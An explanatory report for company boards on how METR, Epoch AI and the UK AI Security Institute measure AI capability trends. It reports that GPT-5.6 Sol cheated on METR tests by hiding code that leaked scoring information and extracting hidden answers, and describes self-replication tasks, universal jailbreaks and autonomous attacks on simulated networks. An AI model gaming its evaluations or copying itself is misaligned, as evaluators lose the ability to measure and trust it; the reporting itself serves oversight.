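*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction, which makes METR's horizons too low. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but giving up after six hours is also evidence that a task is long. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The post is a pseudonymous reanalysis for which AI wrote practically all of the code, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed study, but it makes it harder to tell whether METR's values are too high or too low overall.

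The same reanalysis gives more reason to trust the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. By contrast, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's professionals take twice as long as they should on every task, all horizons are twice as long as they should be. A measured rise from four hours to eight is then a rise from two to four, which is still one doubling. Errors distort the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could cause such a difference. Checking this requires data that METR has not released.

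A projected rate of progress is easier to check against METR's time horizon series than a projected number of hours, as long as all the values come from one version of the series.

### What happens when a model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different results from the same test runs. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard ReAct harness. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

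| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for breaking the test. Leaving these attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

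Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard method would place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be correct, but it is less useful to a board than an independent measurement would be, because some of the evidence came from the developer and METR relied partly on the trend that the model's result should have helped test.

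Another difficulty is that METR can rescore only the cheating it detects. It thinks the wording of the tasks and of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If a company reports a time horizon from its own tests, directors should ask how many attempts involved cheating and what the result would be under each treatment of those attempts.

### Which models and skills it covers

The series mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, so it is somewhat relevant to automated AI research and computer attacks but almost irrelevant to biological weapons and persuasion. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

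New models can take months to appear on METR's page. METR added GPT-5 in the month of its release, but GPT-5.2 about two months after release. After adding Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added no other model for at least three months. It publishes a value once the model is public and METR has an estimate "that we can stand behind", so a model can be missing because it is hard to measure, for example because it cheats or solves almost every task. A period without new values therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress has paused.

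### The main objections

The most sweeping criticism is Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are so unlike real work. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good result would be. The model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, it rarely has to manage a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Lee adds that goals in a real workplace can change during a project, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

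METR accepts most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs and reports that models did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic tests. METR also claims less than many people who use its chart. It says that the time horizon measures progress on well-specified technical tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Witkin's objection gives a board good reason not to use time horizons to predict what a model can do inside the company. It is a weaker objection to using them to check whether one model is better than the last, unless models improve much faster on clean tasks than on messy ones.

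Naam argues that this is happening. Using company data on real research work, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far shorter than METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a 46% success rate in October on research tasks of two to four hours. However, Naam's largest discrepancies involve horizons that other people estimated from Epoch AI's index or projected in scenarios, so part of his criticism applies to extrapolations from METR's measurements rather than to the measurements themselves.

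Witkin also objects that the human times come from an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes these people as skilled contractors, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That answers doubts about their competence but not about the size of the sample. In version 1.1, METR also relied on estimates rather than measured times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which determine the horizons of the newest models. METR acknowledged the shortage when it released that version and said it was working on more long tasks.

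In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% success rate. He argues that reliability is the main weakness of current AI, and that a chart that only requires a model to succeed half the time does not address it. He also thinks people exaggerated the problem of Claude Mythos Preview reaching the limit of METR's tasks, since there is plenty of room left at 80% or 95% success. Naam's version of the 80% chart supports this point, with Mythos at about four hours.

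METR also publishes the 80% horizon, and its trend is very similar. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The 80% horizon is closer to what most companies need in practice, but for Opus 4.6 it varied more with the choice of curve than the 50% horizon did. For a dangerous ability, even 50% may be too demanding a standard, because an attacker who can try as often as they like may need only one success.

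### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. The update is separate from METR's assessment of Anthropic two weeks earlier, which drew on internal evidence. It uses an index called MCI, which METR calculates with a separate modelling method, so a board paper should label each figure as an MCI score or a time horizon.

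According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks help with the ceiling that made earlier time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, but paying professionals to spend days or weeks on a single task is expensive. If METR mostly estimated how long the new tasks take people, as it did for the long tasks in version 1.1, errors in those estimates will matter even more for the best models.

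The update also includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

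These results are relevant to the part of Anthropic's threshold about models that could replace all of its research scientists. A researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running, and a model can have a very long time horizon on coding tasks without being able to do that. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and maths to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. This method works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for most tasks in METR's older series. If developers keep relying on it, time horizons on those tasks could continue to grow quickly while models' research judgement improves much more slowly.

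## Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks, whereas METR uses its own set of tasks to test every model. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself and collects other results from public leaderboards and developers' reports. This approach is cheaper than METR's testing and covers far more models, but most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

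### Comparing models that took different tests

Examiners have the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. They often use item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

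C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The sigmoid function σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1, giving an S-shaped curve like the one METR fits to task length.

Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, WeirdML (a coding test) and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. So a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A test with a steep slope is good at separating models close to its difficulty but nearly useless for separating the rest, because they all score close to 0% or 100%.

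To see how the index links tests, suppose an older and a newer test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the older test, model C took only the newer one, and model B took both.

| Model | Older test | Newer test | Resulting capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 130 (chosen as the starting point) |
| B | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 160 |

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a test:

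C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

With a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 73% is ten points above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is ten points below it. A has a capability of 130 and scored 50% on the older test, so that test's difficulty is also 130. B scored 73% on the older test, which puts its capability at 140, and 27% on the newer one, which puts that test's difficulty at 150. C scored 73% on the newer test, so its capability is 160, 30 points above A's, although A and C never took the same test. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 12% for A on the newer test and 95% for C on the older one.

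The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. Epoch AI needs many such links because single scores are noisy and it also has to estimate the slopes. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative.

The index uses each model's average score on a benchmark, whereas educational testers usually work with the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues chose averages because developers often don't publish results for each question. They note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

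### The scale and the intervals

Like degrees Celsius, ECI points have an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A score of 160 has no meaning by itself, but a director can see that it is 10 points above GPT-5, or half the gap between those two models. Epoch AI also noted that, when it launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double every four months, which is close to METR's own trend. This relationship is a correlation across past models, so a board shouldn't use it to calculate a new model's time horizon.

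In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The published score is the mean of a model's range, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes that noise is greatest for scores around 50%. It uses no information about when a model came out, who made it or how much computing power it required, so any steady rise in scores over time comes from the benchmark results.

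The two anchor models have no intervals because they define the scale, and uncertainty generally grows with distance from them. In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, the interval for GPT-5.1, which scores very close to GPT-5, runs from 148.6 to 150.8. The intervals are wider for the original GPT-4 (120.8 to 130.1) and for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the table (159.3 to 165.8).

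Saturation adds to the uncertainty in capability estimates for the best models. On a test of 43 problems with a slope of 0.1, solving 22 problems instead of 21 raises a model's estimated capability by less than one point, while solving 42 instead of 41 raises it by about seven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of maths problems, so that test can no longer do much to separate the best models.

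Many developers let users choose how much computing a model uses to answer. Epoch AI publishes one score per model, based on the model's best result on each benchmark. The index therefore shows what a model can do with ample computing, and a single score may combine results from several settings. A company that tests its model at one fixed setting will tend to get a lower score for this reason alone.

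Developers also choose which results to publish, and they may leave out the bad ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. It has less protection against developers that train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind.

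### The trend

Epoch AI dates a break in the trend to April 2024. The best available score rose by about 8 points a year before then and by about 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues found the same break in their paper's original units, where the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. One of those units equals about 24 ECI points, so these rates convert to roughly 8 and 16 points a year. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

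In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the later rate at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. If the earlier rate was 8, progress became 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast. Anthropic calculates the same kind of ratio with its internal version of the index. Its threshold for automated research refers to a doubling, which is within the 1.6 to 2.3 range.

The ratio also depends on how one divides the history. Epoch AI has since fitted two separate lines, one for reasoning models from September 2024 and one for other models. The first rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6, for a ratio of 2.3. Ho and colleagues, who looked for a single date at which the whole frontier sped up, got 1.95. The difference comes from the method, which is another reason for a board to settle its method in advance.

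Since September 2024 the frontier has advanced in a straight line, with no sign of a second acceleration in the data up to late summer 2026. Claude Fable 5 then scored 162.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of it, far too close for the index to rank them with confidence. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 when it came out in September. By mid-November the top two models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*.

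Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch AI's data, lists an undated frontier score of 174. It lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch AI's September table has 126. Globaia therefore seems to use a different version of the data, so subtracting the September frontier score of 167 from 174 would not give the progress made since September.

### How soon the index could detect an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. They simulated a world in which models' capabilities suddenly start to improve faster while new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. From this they generated artificial benchmark scores with random noise and calculated the index from the scores alone. They then fitted a two-piece line to the best models, estimating the bend point from the data, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They counted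 the acceleration as detected if the ratio exceeded a set value.

When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Larger accelerations made surprisingly little difference to detection time. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

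The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the method never misses a real doubling. An alarm would raise that chance to only about 23%, because false alarms would outnumber real ones by more than three to one. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. On real data, the method would have missed the largest acceleration on record, in 2024, because the ratio of 1.95 was just under the threshold of 2.

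In practice the delay would be longer than in the simulations, because the index mostly covers released models.

### Why old scores change

A model's capability score can change even if nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together. In the example with three models, suppose a new run raises B's result on the newer test from 27% to 38%. The newer test's estimated difficulty then falls by about five points, and C's capability score falls from 160 to about 155, even though C's own result hasn't changed.

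Real scores shift too, usually by less. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the news site Leodex reported its score as 161, two points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro (*Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*). In Epoch AI's September table, the lead was 0.8 points. At 14 points a year, one point is less than a month of progress, so the change is small but enough to matter in an argument about who is ahead.

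New benchmarks and revised methods both contribute to these changes. A new test is often so hard that almost every model does badly on it, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such tests until better models have taken them. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the scores in the Bayesian update, and it says it may revisit the two anchor models.

Benchmarks can also be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Four months earlier, OpenAI had stopped treating SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, as a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models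 had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September.

Faulty problems lower the measured capability of strong models the most. About a third of the 898 cases in ExploitGym, a test of attacks on software, may be impossible to solve, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. With a slope of 0.1, this correction raises a model's estimated capability relative to the test's difficulty by about five points if it solved 5% of the cases, and by about 21 if it solved 60%. Without the correction, progress would have appeared to slow as models approached 65%.

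Removing a benchmark can favour some companies over others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. If Epoch AI dropped that benchmark, models that also do unusually well on it could lose points relative to their competitors.

As with METR's series, staff should compare an old projection only with scores from the same version of the index, or restate the projection relative to models that appear in both versions. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the public code for the index, so staff can recalculate it if they have kept the data.

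### The cyber version

A general index can miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore applies a modified version of the method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

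Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview reached its score on the capability index about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 predicted, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the index gives much better evidence that both models were ahead of the trend than it does for the exact gap between them.

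The sceptics were partly right, because some had relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version in April. Several of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so the difference became visible only after researchers released harder ones.

The cyber index mostly measures *exploit development*, in which a model must find a way to use a known flaw. It covers little of the work of finding flaws, because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations reported, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for such work at the time, so the extra spending could explain much of the increase. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software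 library, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

Directors should also check where the cyber scores come from. Epoch AI took many from the developers' own documents, including results from tests that only OpenAI or Anthropic can run. It read some others off charts that the UK AI Security Institute published. If a company's internal projection uses the same test results, agreement with the cyber index is weak support for the projection.

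### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark data can't establish this. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but the size of the step depends on the S-curve that Epoch AI chose to convert scores into points, and other curves would fit about as well. IQ has the same problem, since nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

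Lewis considers the choice of curve fairly minor, because replacing the ECI scores with simple ranks gives almost the same results. He is more concerned that researchers design new benchmarks to suit the models available at the time. The index can distinguish faster progress from a change in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness, and real benchmarks do so only approximately.

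Lewis applies this to the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, so some of the apparent speed-up could come from the change in tests. METR's series might be distorted in a similar way, because it joins very short software tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, and its trend steepens near the join. If so, the two series agree partly because they share a flaw. Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive.

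Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published four months before Lewis's essay, answers part of this. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, in METR's time horizons and in a separate maths index. The result held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted and when it adjusted for more frequent releases. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Lewis thinks this fits his explanation, since WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope. Epoch AI suggests the test is unusual because a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

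The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and maths. Software can check the answers in these fields, and developers have focused their training on them. Epoch AI doubts that progress sped up as much elsewhere. A board can be fairly confident that models began to improve faster at programming and maths in 2024, but much less confident that the pace of improvement doubled for AI ability in general.

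Lewis's objection affects some uses of the index more than others. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July 2026 and scored 157.3. The first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others would not change that result, because it uses only the order of the scores and the release dates. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score matters more, and widens the range to between about three and seven months. A slope ratio depends fully on the size of the steps between scores. So does the claim that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, because no earlier model had reached its score and Epoch AI had to compare it with a projected line.

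### One number for several skills

Another objection is that AI models have different strengths, which a single score can't show. Ho and colleagues accept this but chose one number for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the index explained about 81% of the variation in scores, so general capability accounts for most of the differences. The exceptions follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images, while Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench.

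A separate analysis by Epoch AI, which Ho and colleagues summarise, looked for the main patterns in benchmark scores without assuming there was only one. Two patterns explained most of the variation. The first was close to the index. Epoch AI named the second "Claudiness" because strong coding combined with weak vision and maths is common among Claude models. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects Anthropic's index scores more than those of a company whose models are about equally good at everything.

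Other researchers have fitted a version of the index that gives each model four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, independent work on long tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. This version predicted missing results much better than a single score could. It also placed the best models above human experts in scientific knowledge but below them on abstract puzzles, which a single score can't show. However, the data covered only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get one consistent set of skill estimates, the researchers had to add assumptions, including that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, repeated runs gave different positions for some human groups. Four scores describe a model better than one, but each is less certain and depends more on the researchers' assumptions.

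Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for maths and software engineering alongside its general one. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well in maths as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Both specialist indexes use benchmarks that are already part of the general index, so they help explain a general score but can't independently confirm it. The software index is the closer match for a projection about automated research, although writing code is only part of a researcher's job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees.

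## Trend reports from government institutes

METR and Epoch AI mostly measure models that are already public, and their results are strongest for programming and maths. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many models before release, and its tests cover biology and chemistry, which METR's tasks leave out. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Directors at those companies could have seen unpublished results if management passed them on.

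AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public account of the trends, came out on 18 December 2025. It draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023 and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most of its charts plot the best score any model had achieved by a given date. AISI usually had each model attempt each task ten times. It warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast or as a comparison of companies.

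### Results in four fields

| Field | What AISI measured | Human comparison | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Success on "apprentice" tasks | Tasks suited to an early-career professional | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions | PhD-level experts, who scored 38% | 40% below the experts (2022) | Up to 60% above the experts (2025) |
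| Self-replication | Success on 11 simplified tasks | None | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Safeguards | Time an expert needed to get past them | None | 10 minutes (first model) | Over 7 hours (a model released six months later) |

AISI sorted its cyber security tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need, so 50% means that the best models solve half of the apprentice tasks, not that they beat half of all apprentices. AISI's definition of an apprentice also varies, from less than a year of experience in its summary to one to three years in its glossary. The top level covers tasks that require at least ten years of experience, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could solve any of them.

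A model's cyber score depends partly on its harness, the tools and instructions around it. AISI raised one leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work on the harness. In a related test, AISI's best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text that an unimproved harness needed. A company that puts more effort into its harness than AISI does will get higher scores from the same model, and AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do.

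AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each of biology and chemistry and gave them to experts with PhDs or similar experience. It reports models' scores relative to the experts' scores, so a score 60% above the biology experts' 38% is about 61%, not 98%. The chemistry experts scored 48%, so a model that got 60% on both sets would be 58% above the experts in biology but only 25% above them in chemistry. The charts will also flatten as models approach a perfect score, which is only 163% above the biology experts' score.

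AISI also tested models on tasks closer to laboratory work. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, whose score in biology was 44%. Models first wrote workable instructions for complex experiments in late 2024, as judged by AI graders on a ten-point scale. AISI had some of these instructions confirmed in a laboratory.

In one study, non-experts who used leading models to write an experimental protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have. The study is better evidence about misuse than a question set because it measures what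 people produced, but a feasible protocol is not a completed experiment. AISI adds that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but gives no figures for this.

Self-replication means a model copies itself onto other computers without anyone asking it to. AISI's benchmark for this, RepliBench, has 20 tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider, and the published trend uses 11 of them. The 60% success rate applies to simplified, separate tasks, whereas in a real attempt a model would have to complete several in a row without being noticed. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. The best models also did well mainly at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and stay in place.

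The safeguards result compares how long AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two unnamed models. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The newer model took about 40 times as long. That is a large improvement, but it comes from one test of each model in one of the most heavily defended fields, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. If management projects that a stronger model will come with stronger safeguards, directors should ask who is building those safeguards.

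### What a reader can't do with the report

AISI doesn't name the models or companies in its results. To prevent misuse, it also withholds the details of high-risk tasks and how it runs them, and it publishes aggregated results instead of a record of each attempt.

This rules out most of the calculations a board would want. Directors can't find their own company's model on a chart or measure its distance from the leader. Their staff can't refit the trend from a different starting year, remove a faulty task, or place an internal score on AISI's scale. Because the charts show only the best result so far, a company could fall a year behind without the charts changing. AISI also plots each model at its original release date but sometimes tested a later version, so it may be underestimating the pace of improvement in some places.

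The report is still useful for checking the general direction of a company's claims. If management believed that models were far from matching experts at laboratory troubleshooting, the published figures would contradict that belief. Directors who need a more precise check can ask management for the results AISI privately gave the company about its own models.

One trend in AISI's report, the lag between freely available models and the best closed ones, is based on other organisations' data. AISI estimated the lag at four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from an index by the company Artificial Analysis. The eight-month figure comes from METR's time horizons, so it isn't independent of METR's figures.

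### The cyber time horizon

AISI also applied METR's time horizon method to its own cyber tasks. In early 2023, the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same chance on tasks that take an expert over an hour. AISI estimated that this task length doubled about every eight months and called that doubling time an upper bound, so the true time could be shorter.

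The trend looked much steeper by May 2026, when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, the institute had estimated that both the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

Some of this change may come from the choice of years. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the chart in the Trends Report starts in early 2023. METR's doubling time also gets much shorter when the fit starts later. But the February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

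Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI did not publish a new doubling time, because it could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. It also had few tasks hard enough to test them. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The upper ends of the two models' intervals are therefore very high, as with METR's strongest models.

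AISI got these results despite allowing a model only 2.5 million tokens per task, tokens being the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, and without it success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. It also makes the published horizons much shorter. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, but that estimate applies only at this limit. A company that tested the same model with a higher limit would probably report a longer horizon, so directors should ask for the token limit along with any internal cyber figure.

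AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few measured times for the six longest tasks. As a check, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, close to its own 4.7. The agreement is informative because the two organisations use different tasks, but they use the same method, so any errors in it would affect both results.

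### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The tasks behind the time horizon each test a narrow skill. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can combine many such skills in an attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending. AISI records how many steps each model completes as it uses more tokens, up to 100 million, so even models that don't finish provide data.

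In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial system. AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower. A board that records a result should therefore also record which version of the model AISI tested.

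| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to rank two models. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with a rate from 7% to 65%. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer because one model always failed and the other two succeeded in every run they finished.

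Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), posted on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Time and cost are worth recording because they can still separate models once they all succeed every time.

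Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in this test gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI will correct this in the next version and test starting points both inside and outside the network. If a future model does worse on the new version, the corrected setup alone could explain the drop.

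Help Net Security lists further differences from a real attack. The network was small and had automatic protection, but it had no security team to respond, no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own.

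OpenAI claims that Astra reached its Critical threshold while GPT-5.6 Sol was only High. In this test, an outside body found a very large difference between the two models on the same range, as one would expect from those ratings. Zero Energy was not a real system, so whether Astra is Critical remains OpenAI's judgement.

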